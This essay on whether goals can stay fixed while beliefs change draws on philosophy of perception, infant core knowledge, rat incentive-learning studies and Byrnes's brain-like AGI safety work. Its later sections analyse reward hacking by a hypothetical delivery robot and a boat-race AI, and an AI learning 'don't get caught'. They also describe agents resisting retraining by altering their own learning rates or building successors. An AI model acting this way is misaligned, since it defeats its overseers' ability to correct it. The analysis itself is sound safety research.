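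Intermediate positions have become more common among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes E. J. Green's proposal that beliefs can affect perception only within strict limits, and Jakob Hohwy's suggestion that they do so only when the sensory input is noisy or uncertain. Hohwy is responding to predictive processing, a family of theories in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. Some philosophers have inferred from these theories that beliefs, at the top, must shape perception at every level. Drayson replies that this doesn't follow, because each level can influence the one directly below it without influencing every level further down.

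Goals might be encapsulated within limits too. Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to "the house with the blue door". At noon, if only one door is blue, the robot can identify the house without using its beliefs. At dusk, when one door might be blue and another might be grey, it has to use what it knows about the street. Its beliefs would then help determine what counts as success, but only where the goal had left this open.

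### Fear that survives reassurance

Fear supplies information, as vision does, and also moves an agent to act, as a goal must. A passenger may know that her flight is safer than the drive to the airport, sincerely say so, and still grip the armrest in terror. In *The Significance of Recalcitrant Emotion* (2003), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists despite the person's conflicting judgment. Such cases are awkward for theories that treat fear as partly a judgment that one is in danger. These theories imply that the passenger judges both that she is in danger and that she is not, but she seems to have concluded that she isn't and to be afraid anyway.

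Marley-Payne describes a similar case, a visitor on a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon. She is sure that the glass will hold, and would change her mind if the staff told her otherwise. Yet she trembles, sweats and hurries to get across, and nothing the staff say changes that. The philosopher Tamar Gendler attributes this behaviour to an alief, her term for a state in which a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act occur together automatically. The visitor's alief is roughly "long drop, danger, get off", even though she believes that she is safe.

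Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, describes two rival explanations of such conflicts. One is that the person is irrational and believes both that she is safe and that she isn't. The other is that her mind contains separate sets of beliefs, each closed to the others. Thompson doubts that psychology needs a new kind of state, since philosophers already recognise implicit beliefs, which can guide action without being consciously considered. He thinks a conflict between someone's considered judgment and an implicit belief isn't mysterious enough to require anything more.

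He may well be right about the label, but the visitor's fear is relevant to goals whichever explanation is correct, because in each case something moves her to act and resists what she consciously believes. If her mind is divided, even an ordinary belief can be encapsulated, provided it belongs to a set of beliefs that the relevant evidence does not reach.

The visitor trembling on the bridge might have something closer to a reflex than to a goal, because trembling involves no planning. The nervous flyer is a better example. She may look up sleeper trains, choose holidays she can reach by ferry and turn down a job that involves travel. Her fear seems to guide plans that draw on many kinds of beliefs, but her belief that flying is safe does nothing to remove it. That would make her fear a human example of a goal isolated in one direction.

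But she may simply want to avoid being terrified, and believe, correctly, that she will be terrified on a plane. Then her plans come from an ordinary desire, and only the feeling resists her beliefs. Offering her a reliable sedative could distinguish the two explanations. She should then be willing to fly if she wanted only to avoid the terror, but should still prefer the train if the fear had given her the goal of staying off planes. Many nervous flyers do take something to calm themselves and then board, which suggests that they were trying to avoid the feeling.

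Others board without a sedative and put up with the fear. Like the viewer who knows that the two lines are equal, they have an impression they can't remove, but they don't let it determine what they believe or do.

### Encapsulated, or only slow to change

Gendler holds that we can revise beliefs as soon as the evidence changes, but that the states behind habits change slowly. If speed is the only difference, a recalcitrant fear is not encapsulated, and enough evidence would eventually remove it, even if one conversation does not.

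Marley-Payne argues that how quickly a state responds to evidence does not distinguish the two kinds of state. He imagines Thomas, a student who is confused when he first reads a proof that there are different sizes of infinity, and who believes the theorem only after going through the proof several times. The kind of evidence also matters. Another of his characters, Rich, sees nothing wrong with eating meat. Descriptions of the industry's cruelty don't change his mind, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would. His opinion could look encapsulated to someone who only argued with him.

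Even the Müller-Lyer illusion depends on experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Western adults are more susceptible to it than adults elsewhere, that some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune, and that children are more susceptible than adults of the same culture. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich conclude that the visual system is "diachronically" penetrable, meaning that long experience can change how it works. They add that the findings do not show that a belief can alter the illusion while someone is looking at it, or that an adult's experience can alter it at all. Encapsulation restricts what a system can use while it works, so a system can satisfy Fodor's definition even if years of experience have shaped its database.

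Experience can still change a person's fears in adulthood. In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly faces what she is afraid of, perhaps by sitting in a flight simulator and then taking short flights, and for many people the fear subsides. This is compatible with encapsulation if the fear system learns directly from the uneventful flights and never draws on the patient's opinion of air safety. But many therapists think that exposure works by contradicting the patient's prediction that the plane will crash or that she will lose control. If that prediction is a belief, her beliefs do affect the fear, and only certain experiences can change that belief.

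Laboratory experiments give some support to the view that beliefs can affect fear. People who have learned to expect an electric shock after a signal usually sweat less at the signal once the experimenter tells them that no more shocks will come. This happens at once, whereas repeated exposure to the signal without shocks reduces fear slowly. But a fear learned in one afternoon in a laboratory may be easier to reduce by instruction than one that has lasted for twenty years.

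The evidence on pain, which also moves people to act, is mixed as well. Expecting relief from a dummy pill seems to reduce pain, but the philosophers Laurenz Casser and Sam Clarke argue that the pain in the thermal grill illusion is independent of what people judge. In this illusion, harmless warm and cool bars placed side by side cause a burning pain. The encyclopedia treats the question as open.

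A successful course of exposure may not even remove the original fear. Fears that have subsided often return after a long gap or in a new setting. A patient who feels cured after a month of short flights may be as frightened as ever on her first flight in five years. Because of such relapses, many psychologists think the patient learns a second response that suppresses the fear. If so, the uneventful flights change the fear's role but leave much of its content in place.

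## Core knowledge, which later learning leaves in place

Some developmental psychologists think that people who study physics learn a new account of solid objects without losing the one they had as babies. In *Science and Core Knowledge*, Carey and Spelke (1996) argue that infants have a few specialised systems for representing the world, called core knowledge, which stay constant for life while other knowledge changes. If they are right, a mind can learn a great deal that contradicts one of its parts without changing that part, which is close to what the designer of a stable goal wants.

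In 1996 Carey and Spelke listed four core systems, for objects, agents, number and space. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, added a possible fifth for recognising social partners. Spelke now counts at least six, with separate systems for places and geometry. Each system has its own domain and its own principles. Kinzler and Spelke give three for objects:

- **Cohesion:** objects move as connected, bounded wholes.
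- **Continuity:** objects move on connected, unobstructed paths.
- **Contact:** objects affect each other's motion when, and only when, they touch.

Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) places core knowledge systems between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously from birth, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. Spelke also regards them as at least fairly encapsulated.

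### Two toys behind a screen

Babies can't describe what they expect, so psychologists often measure how long they look, on the assumption that an infant will look longer at an unexpected event than at a similar but expected one. Spelke (2000) describes an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. A 5-month-old saw one toy animal on a stage, and then a screen hid it. The experimenter showed the infant a second, identical toy and put it behind the screen too. When the screen came away, the infant saw one toy on some trials and two on others.

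Wynn's infants looked longer at one toy than at two, so they seem to have kept track of both toys while neither was in sight. An infant who had forgotten the first toy should have found two toys more surprising, since only one had ever been visible at a time. Other researchers found that infants still responded to the number of objects when an Elmo puppet turned into an Ernie puppet behind the screen, so they were not just remembering colours or shapes.

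Older infants show the same ability when they act. After watching two objects go into a box and getting only one back, they search the box longer than infants who saw one object go in. They also crawl towards a box with three cookies rather than one with two. But they show no preference for eight cookies over four, apparently because they can track only about three objects at once.

Limits like this help researchers look for the same system in adults. In one task, adults watch eight identical circles, a few of which flash before they all start to move, and try to keep track of the ones that flashed. They can follow about four. Like infants, they succeed when objects pass behind something, and fail when objects shrink out of existence and reappear. If lines join the circles into pairs, like barbells, adults can't track the separate ends. Changes in colour and shape don't affect their tracking,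 even though adults believe that objects don't change like this while hidden. Shared limits are only indirect evidence that one system has lasted since infancy, but the tracking results suggest that it works without using what adults believe.

### How a core system differs from a theory

Carey and Spelke see four differences between core systems and scientific theories. They were replying to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks that children construct, revise and replace theories from the start, much as scientists do.

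| | Core system | Scientific theory |
|---|---|---|
| How people identify the things it covers | From how things look and move | Often indirectly, with instruments such as cloud chambers |
| Who has it | Humans and other animals, including 2-day-old chicks | Only humans |
| What it can guide | Particular tasks and responses | Reasoning and action in general |
| What later learning does | Adds to it | May revise or replace it |

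The last row is about persistence. Carey and Spelke think core systems survive even where they are wrong. For example, a physicist who accepts quantum mechanics, which contradicts the continuity principle, still has an object system that follows that principle. People also never revise plenty of ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that B comes before C, but they have no reason to revise it.

The row about guidance is less encouraging for building a goal this way. Infants can extrapolate the path of an object that moves out of sight, but some of the principles they use to do this don't guide their reaching for the same object. A planner could not freely use a goal that worked only for certain responses, which is the same defect a sub-doxastic goal has.

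If core systems never change, people need some other way to acquire ideas that go beyond them. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey calls one such process Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. Quine. Her main example is counting. Infants can represent up to about three objects exactly and compare larger numbers approximately. At 6 months, they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven objects.

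1. A child learns to recite "one, two, three, four". At first the words get most of their meaning from their order in the list. Carey calls a set of symbols like this a placeholder structure.
2. The child connects the first few words to small groups of things. This is slow work. A child who understands "one" may use "two" for six to nine months before it means exactly two.
3. The child works out that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. She can now represent exact numbers with no upper limit.

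Carey argues that nobody could translate the new system into the old one, so a child can't acquire the new system by testing guesses stated in the old terms. Rips and Hespos object that if a process leads from the old system to the new one, it must be possible to translate between them. Carey replies that the child is constructing a language, which is different from translating into one she already has.

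On either view, the child doesn't need to erase the earlier systems. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) writes that mathematicians working on difficult problems activate the same core systems as children and ordinary adults do in simple numerical tasks.

A person can also learn many facts while keeping an old framework. Carey and Spelke describe ten adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome, a rare developmental condition, who knew about as much about animals as typical young adolescents. But they still organised this knowledge as preschool children do, around how animals behave. None had developed the later theory, in which animals and plants are both living things with bodies that keep them alive. A robot's world model might similarly gain many facts about parcels without changing the framework its goal relies on.

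### Adults who know better

Some of the best-known evidence that old ideas persist after people learn new ones comes from adults who have studied science. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Half the statements agreed with intuition and half conflicted with it, according to Scientific American. For example, "The moon orbits the earth" is true and seems true to a child, while "The earth orbits the sun" is true but conflicts with the impression that the ground is still and the sun moves.

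The students were slower and less accurate when science contradicted intuition, and this held across ten domains, including astronomy, evolution, genetics, physiology and waves. If learning the science had erased the earlier ideas, nothing would have slowed them down. Some of the delay might have come from harder statements, but pairs such as the moon and the earth reduce this problem because both statements are about one body orbiting another. Shtulman concludes that science "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions", in a passage from the paper quoted by Occidental College, where he teaches.

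However, the students still gave mostly correct answers. The old idea had survived, but it no longer determined what they said. A goal that survived like this would keep its content but lose most of its influence on what the agent does. Suppose the robot learns that its parcel should go to number 21, and its old goal of delivering to number 12 persists like the belief that the sun goes round the earth. The robot might hesitate outside number 12, or even stop there when in a hurry, but it would usually drive on to number 21. That wouldn't satisfy a designer who wanted the original goal to last, and it would also worry an engineer who thought she had corrected the goal.

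The experiment also poses a problem for Carey and Spelke, who treat children's ideas about astronomy and biology as theories that later learning can replace, not as core knowledge. If these ideas also survive later learning, then persistence is not unique to core knowledge, and a goal that an agent acquires through experience might leave a lasting trace too.

### Disputes over whether the core is constant

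In her reply to the commentaries on her 2022 book, *What Babies Know*, Spelke addresses doubts about the experiments and the theory. Adolph and Schmuckler accuse her of reading too much into where babies look. She answers that experiments on babies' reaching support the findings about objects, and that animals that can walk soon after birth show similar knowledge in their movements.

Brian Scholl, who did much of the research on how adults track objects, suggests that core systems are simply perceptual systems. If so, their persistence is no more surprising than that of the Müller-Lyer illusion, and they provide no new model for a goal. Spelke replies that navigating to a place out of sight, or remembering that two people are close, is hard to describe as perception.

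Other critics think infants could learn what Spelke and Carey take to be innate. Vincent Reid proposes that some visual learning happens before birth, from light that reaches the womb. Fei Xu and Gopnik suggested in response to Carey that rapid statistical learning might produce the core systems from simpler beginnings. Carey answered that nobody had yet shown this for any core domain. Spelke points out that rats raised in darkness and chicks raised under controlled conditions perceive the world at least as well as newborn babies. This dispute matters little for goals, since an encapsulated system need not be innate.

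Kaicher, Conti and colleagues (2024), in *Is core knowledge a natural subdivision of infant cognition?*, doubt that core knowledge is a distinct kind of cognition. Babies, for example, hear a continuous range of speech sounds as sharply separate categories. This ability appears early, works automatically and exists in other animals, but Spelke doesn't call it core knowledge. She replies that such abilities make perceiving and reasoning more efficient, whereas a core system supplies knowledge about a particular domain. If Kaicher and colleagues are right, it would be risky to assume that a motive is permanent just because it appears early and works automatically.

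Liu and Xu present the most direct challenge, arguing that people can revise core principles. They showed adults and preschoolers a few events that violated these principles, such as a ball passing through a wall or someone repeatedly taking a roundabout route to a goal. Afterwards, the participants were more likely to predict similar violations in new events. They resisted this change more when the events involved objects. Some supposed that the ball had gone through a gap beside the wall. Participants more readily accepted that a person might just like to jump.

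Spelke answers that these predictions express explicit beliefs, which can change while the core system underneath stays the same. This is possible, but it makes her claim hard to test, since she can attribute any change in what people say to their beliefs. One test would be to ask participants for the predictions during another demanding task. If they went back to expecting walls to stop balls, the old principle would have survived. Kinzler and Spelke report a similar result. When adults' attention is stretched, core properties still guide how they track objects, but finer distinctions between kinds of objects often don't.

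### From knowing about goals to having one

Even if core knowledge never changes, it is knowledge rather than a goal. This is true even of the system for agents, which represents other people's goals. According to Kinzler and Spelke, infants see people's actions as directed towards goals by efficient means, and don't see the motions of inanimate objects that way. But a baby who understands that someone is reaching for a ball doesn't therefore want the ball, or want that person to have it. In Martínez's terms, the baby's representation is indicative, and a goal has to be imperative. Similarly, a robot could have a permanent system for working out what customers want without having the goal of giving it to them.

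On Spelke's account, the agent system keeps constant the general principle that actions have goals, but infants learn from evidence which goal a person has. She cites an experiment in which 3-month-olds learned equally easily that someone was reaching for an object or for a place, depending on what they had seen.

Core knowledge might also help a goal last less directly, by preserving the concepts that define it. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space can still want it moved to the kitchen, because she still sees it as a single solid object. But she could keep seeing it that way and decide she no longer wants it moved.

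Infants' preferences between people are more like goals, because they affect what infants choose. Kinzler and Spelke describe an experiment in which 12-month-olds in Boston watched one person speak English and another speak French, while each offered a different food. The infants tended to reach for the English speaker's food. But this preference depends on experience, since it favours speakers of whichever language the child has grown up hearing. A system that produced it would have a fixed rule for forming preferences rather than a fixed preference, like Carruthers's proposed module for social status.

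A liking for helpful people would be a better candidate for a fixed motive. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues had infants watch a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. When the researchers offered the infants those last two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

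Spelke doubts that infants' choice of the helper shows moral judgment. They might have seen the helper as better at getting things done, or found it interesting because it engaged with another character, without understanding that it was helping. Hamlin (2023) maintains in *Core morality?* that young infants do understand social goals.

Hamlin's own laboratory and at least one other replicated the hill experiment, but several others failed to. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) then reported a much larger replication, called ManyBabies 4. Researchers in 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the social version, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a control version, the characters pushed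 an inanimate object instead, and 55.85 per cent of infants chose the character that pushed it up. That result did not differ reliably from chance or from the result in the social version.

This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment with 28 infants. The preference may still exist but be weak, develop later or appear only in other situations, but the hill experiment no longer gives much reason to think that babies start life with a liking for helpers. Even a successful replication would not have shown that the liking resists new beliefs. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same children for years and see whether they still favoured helpers after learning, for example, that helping can be foolish or insincere.

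Social motives may also be among the easier parts of core knowledge to change. Jenkin and Markson argue in *Learning in the Social Being System* that the system for social partners differs from the other core systems and is open to revision. For instance, three-month-olds tend to look longer at faces of their own race, but this depends on the race of their families and of the people around them. Spelke attributes such changes to perception, which becomes quicker and more vivid for familiar faces. She predicts that the core system itself is constant, but acknowledges that this prediction is largely untested. In 2007, she and Kinzler wrote that they hoped people's core conceptions of social groups would prove open to change, since those conceptions might contribute to conflict and war.

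## A fixed source of value beside a learning world model

Infants' core systems are systems of knowledge, whereas hunger and thirst are closer to goals. An experimenter can change an animal's hunger or thirst in an afternoon without teaching the animal anything new about the world. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food still knows what the lever does after it has eaten its fill. Whether it keeps pressing depends on how its wants are connected to its beliefs and to its body.

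### Rats that must taste the food first

In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then let some of them eat freely before returning them to the lever. The lever now delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't find out during the test what the pellets were like on a full stomach. The full rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets on an earlier day when they weren't hungry. Otherwise they pressed as often as the hungry rats. The reverse also held, according to *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999). Rats trained on a full stomach didn't press more when hungry unless they had already eaten the food while hungry.

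Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same pattern with drinks. First, 32 rats drank a flavoured solution, some while thirsty and others while not. All the rats were then trained, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. In the test, the lever again delivered nothing.

| State when first drinking the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
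|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row weren't thirsty, yet they pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats. They lacked what psychologists call incentive learning, which means finding out through experience how good something is in a given bodily state. In a further experiment, rats earned one drink with a lever and another with a chain. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had previously tried when not thirsty. So they were combining their knowledge of what each action led to with a separately stored value for each drink.

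The stored value stayed the same while the rat's needs changed, which suggests that it is distinct from the rat's beliefs about levers. But beliefs might still be able to alter it. One could say that a rat that drinks when it isn't thirsty learns that the drink is not much good in that state, and that this new belief makes it want the drink less.

Rats don't always need to taste the food in their new state before they change their behaviour. Balleine's full rats kept pressing the lever but often didn't push open the flap to the food tray. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) had thirsty rats perform two actions in a row for sugar solution, then gave them an injection that made them ill. The next day, the rats did less of the second action, but they did less of the first only if they had tasted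 the sugar again since their illness. Robert Rescorla had found that rats would change their behaviour without tasting again, but his rats had no flap to push, so their actions may have been closer to the reward. The amount of training matters too. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that after long training, full rats pressed somewhat less whether or not they had tasted the food in that state.

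Anthony Dickinson, who did much of this work, once had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the stalls.

### A salt lever that rats learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats' learned repulsion from a lever could turn into wanting at once. In their experiment, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The twelve rats soon learned to back away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce a craving for salt, a state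 none of them had ever been in.

The first time the salt lever appeared the next day, before the rats had tasted any salt in their new state, they went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. A lever that predicted nothing still didn't attract them, so the drugs had not simply made them keen on levers. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever no longer attracted them.

The rats' wants changed although they had learned nothing new about the lever, which signaled salt both before and after the injection. This is good evidence that a want can change independently of beliefs. It is weaker evidence about goals, since gnawing at a lever is not a plan for getting salt. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which rats in the same state failed to choose actions that would have brought them salt. No one tested whether the craving could survive a new belief.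 Apparently a rule stayed fixed, that salt is good when the body is short of it, rather than a constant desire for salt.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If we leave out later rewards, it comes to this:

attraction of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the value the rat has learned for the cue, and κ depends on the rat's bodily state. Suppose r is −2. In the rat's bodily state during training, κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so the cue's attraction is −2. If the craving raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5, and the attraction rises to about 3 although r hasn't changed. However, the same κ would also have attracted the rat to the lever that predicted nothing, so κ must be specific to salt.

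*Reward Bases*, a later model, makes this explicit. The animal learns a separate prediction for each kind of reward, and its bodily state sets the weight of each. A lever that predicts one unit of salt and no sugar is worth −2 when salt's weight is −2, and 3 as soon as that weight becomes 3. The value of a sugar lever doesn't change. This closely resembles the delivery robot's expected value calculation.

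### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the results of both kinds of experiment follow from how the brain is divided. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he distinguishes a learning subsystem from a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. It contains almost no knowledge at birth and builds the animal's world model from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits, such as those for hunger, pain and fear of heights. It supplies the rewards that shape the desires formed in the learning subsystem.

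The steering subsystem can't directly use anything the learning subsystem knows. Evolution couldn't give it a circuit for debt or soy sauce, because learning determines which neurons represent them. On Byrnes's account, it instead receives predictions of a few things that its circuits can use, such as that a salty taste is coming.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes uses this to explain the rats' behavior. The salt arrived as soon as the lever retracted, after eight seconds, so the lever triggered a prediction of salt, and the innate rule for salt gave that prediction its value. A rat working for a drink had to press a lever, walk to the tray and open the flap. Byrnes suggests that specific bodily predictions fade over such a gap, leaving only a general, learned estimate of how well things are going. For a rat that had drunk the solution only when thirsty,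 this estimate was out of date. The explanation fits the finding that rats adjust the action nearest the reward first, although Byrnes knew of that finding when he proposed it.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, offer some anatomical support for the two-subsystem idea. New atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex repeats a small number of types many times. We would expect this pattern if the deep regions held many special-purpose circuits and the cortex were a general learning machine. But Chen and Macosko took the idea from Byrnes, so they are not an independent source for it, and the variety of cells doesn't establish what the cells do. They also point out that innate drives are not completely fixed, since puberty, body fat and social dominance can change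 their strength.

In Byrnes's model, one learning algorithm updates the world model from what the agent perceives, while another updates the agent's desires from reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he gives the example of learning from someone that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. This changes his world model but not his desires. The fact may still affect what he does, perhaps by changing which flight he books. But if he tries a new activity and enjoys it, he acquires a desire to do it again.

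This comes close to an insulated goal, because the agent can plan with what it hears about Kampala while its desires respond only to reward. But Byrnes thinks that people's rewards depend partly on their thoughts, so a new belief can change a desire through the reward it causes. If you learn that a friend is in hospital in Kampala, imagining her there may be as unpleasant as stubbing your toe, and that displeasure can change what you want. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the reward independent of what the agent thinks, which Byrnes considers dangerous for other reasons.

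### Why a fixed reward doesn't fix the goal

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an AI design with a similar division. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an agent whose cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is built in, and training cannot alter it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as when the agent is damaged or breaks a built-in rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent tries to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run. In slides by LeCun (2022), the trainable part also implements subgoals.

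LeCun's intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, and his critic is a value function. A reward function is the signal that training treats as the standard of good outcomes. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the reward to come. A common way to learn this estimate is temporal difference learning, which corrects it after each step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

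V(s) is the estimate for the agent's situation s, r is the reward it receives, and s′ is the situation that follows. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 whenever a doorbell camera recognises the label on its parcel. The drive gives a reward of −2, so the robot has learned that a delivery is worth 8. One day, a spare camera that the engineers use for tests at the depot recognises the label, and the robot receives 10 without driving anywhere. If the learned value of showing the label to this camera starts at 0, α is 0.5 and no further reward follows, the value rises to 5 the first time, then to 7.5 and 8.75. Because 8.75 is more than 8, the robot now prefers the spare camera to delivering to Mill Lane.

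Nobody has changed the reward function. A second robot with the same reward function, but no spare camera at its depot, would still value deliveries. So the same fixed reward can produce different goals, depending on what the agent experiences. With enough experience, the two robots might come to share a goal, but both would then value the trick rather than deliveries. An agent that plans might not need to discover the trick by accident, since it could use an accurate world model to predict that the spare camera would work.

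Evolution has the same difficulty. Chen and Macosko note that an innate drive for high-calorie food that served our ancestors well now makes people want processed sugar. They compare this to an AI system that learned to circle endlessly collecting power-ups in a boat-racing game, because this scored more than finishing the race.

An immutable module also needs an input to score. If it reads only the sensors, it can't score outcomes the agent is imagining. It could read the world model instead, but then it would be as exposed to changes in the model's descriptions as the robot's encapsulated evaluator was. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that a design like LeCun's could perhaps lead to a kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost. Making the module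 immutable doesn't solve that problem, because it only preserves whatever the designers put there.

### Whether to stop updating desires

If more training brings the robot closer to the spare camera, an engineer might stop training its desires by setting α to 0 in the value function, while the world model keeps learning. Byrnes thinks an agent needs to keep learning about the world to get anything important done, but he is less worried about what it would lose if its desires stopped changing. It can still plan with old desires and new facts, although it might be slower to form useful habits.

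His 2025 essay describes a dilemma about whether an agent's desires should keep updating. If they do, they will come to fit the reward function more and more exactly, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, a capable agent might discover that it can get approval by threatening people's families. If the desires stop updating, they depend on what the agent had learned by then, and they may not clearly apply to anything new.

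In ordinary machine learning, stopping training early can keep a model from learning the errors in its data when the intended pattern is simpler than those errors. Byrnes doubts that designers could likewise stop after an agent has learned what they meant and before it has learned to exploit their mistakes. For example, they might try to teach it not to mislead people by punishing it when someone notices that it has. He expects the agent to learn "don't get caught" first, because the punishment follows directly from someone's annoyance, and this would leave no good early version to preserve.

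An engineer could instead install the desire by hand. In 2023 Byrnes suggested finding the concept of human flourishing inside an AI's world model, attaching a very strong desire to it, and ensuring that this desire never faded and that no other desire became as strong. He has since become more pessimistic about this. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, which shift as the agent learns. Suppose a helpful AI could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of her faith. Some of our associations with helpfulness favour doing so and others count against it, so a desire to be helpful doesn't settle whether the AI should.

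A person in this position would keep thinking and notice how each possibility made them feel. Byrnes argues that an AI with frozen desires and no human social instincts would have nothing similar to guide it. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused old concept with better ones that had no desire attached, and become indifferent. In the most severe form of this, called an ontological crisis, the goal has no definition at all in the agent's new terms.

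Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because "flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we consult our whole moral sense without noticing, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. A reader commented on the essay that language models such as Claude already reason about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions picked up from text and training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that the strange cases people put to language models are not truly new, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

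The two sides of the dilemma don't have equal support. In the boat game, a real system exploited its reward, but the prediction of what frozen desires would do rests on an argument about a kind of AI that Byrnes says has not been invented yet. He acknowledges that people who worry about frozen desires disagree widely about how bad the result would be.

### A detector that learns only when people are present

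There is an option between updating all desires and freezing them all, and Byrnes thinks human compassion relies on it. The brainstem has crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. When these fire, they train a second detector to pick up signs of a person in one's thoughts. When nobody is there, the learned detector stops learning but keeps working. In his view, this is why people can feel for someone they are only thinking about, and why most don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends.

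Suppose the delivery robot learns to predict how unhappy a customer will be with a wet parcel, and after meeting many customers, its prediction is −6. It then makes 30 wet deliveries to houses where nobody is home, and receives no complaints. If it treats each silence as a result of 0 and learns at a constant rate of 0.1, its prediction shrinks to −6 × 0.9³⁰, or about −0.25, and it has little reason to keep parcels dry. If it learns only when a customer is at the door, its prediction stays at −6.

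Byrnes imagines a supernatural being offering him a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens would be unpleasant, even though he has never met one and they may have no faces. An AI whose rewards depend only on its visible behaviour would face no penalty for the same act, and if such acts kept bringing reward, it would learn to favour them.

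This is a promising way to protect a desire from misleading evidence without closing it to all evidence, but it requires that the agent cannot control when it learns. Otherwise, a robot that disliked complaints could time its deliveries for when customers were out. The mechanism can also lock in a mistake. If the thought of a spider causes alarm, and the brain treats that alarm as confirmation, thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it. Byrnes also presents the detector as a simplified hypothesis. The reader who brought up Claude objected that for most of history people saw slaves suffer every day and felt little compassion. On that view, much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, through the world model, and people's desires are more open to new ideas than Byrnes's account suggests.

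### Whether an agent would protect its own goals

So far, the designer has decided which desires can change. An agent that understands how it learns might decide for itself. Bostrom's claim that agents have reason to protect their final goals rests on an argument that Byrnes also accepts, with some exceptions. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The agent wants the world to be a certain way in the future.
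2. It understands that what it does later will depend on what it wants then.
3. It judges every option by its present desires, including options that would change those desires.
4. If its desires changed, it would probably do less to bring about what it wants now.
5. It has some way to prevent the change.
6. So it will prevent the change, unless something else it wants outweighs the loss.

Suppose the robot expects to make 90 more deliveries if it keeps its goal, and 20 if training replaces that goal with a love of full batteries. It values each delivery at 10, so it compares 900 with 200. The later robot would be content with its batteries, but that doesn't affect the calculation because the present robot gives batteries no value. Byrnes gives the human example of a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament. If someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would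 leave him at peace with the world as it is, he will refuse because he wants the campaign to succeed.

An agent could protect its goal by avoiding experiences that would change it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. An AI might also protect its goal more directly, for example by changing its own learning rates or building a successor with the same goals. Beliefs help to protect the goal here, since an agent that doesn't understand its training can't avoid it. But an agent that avoids experiences that might change its desires also misses whatever else it would have learned from them.

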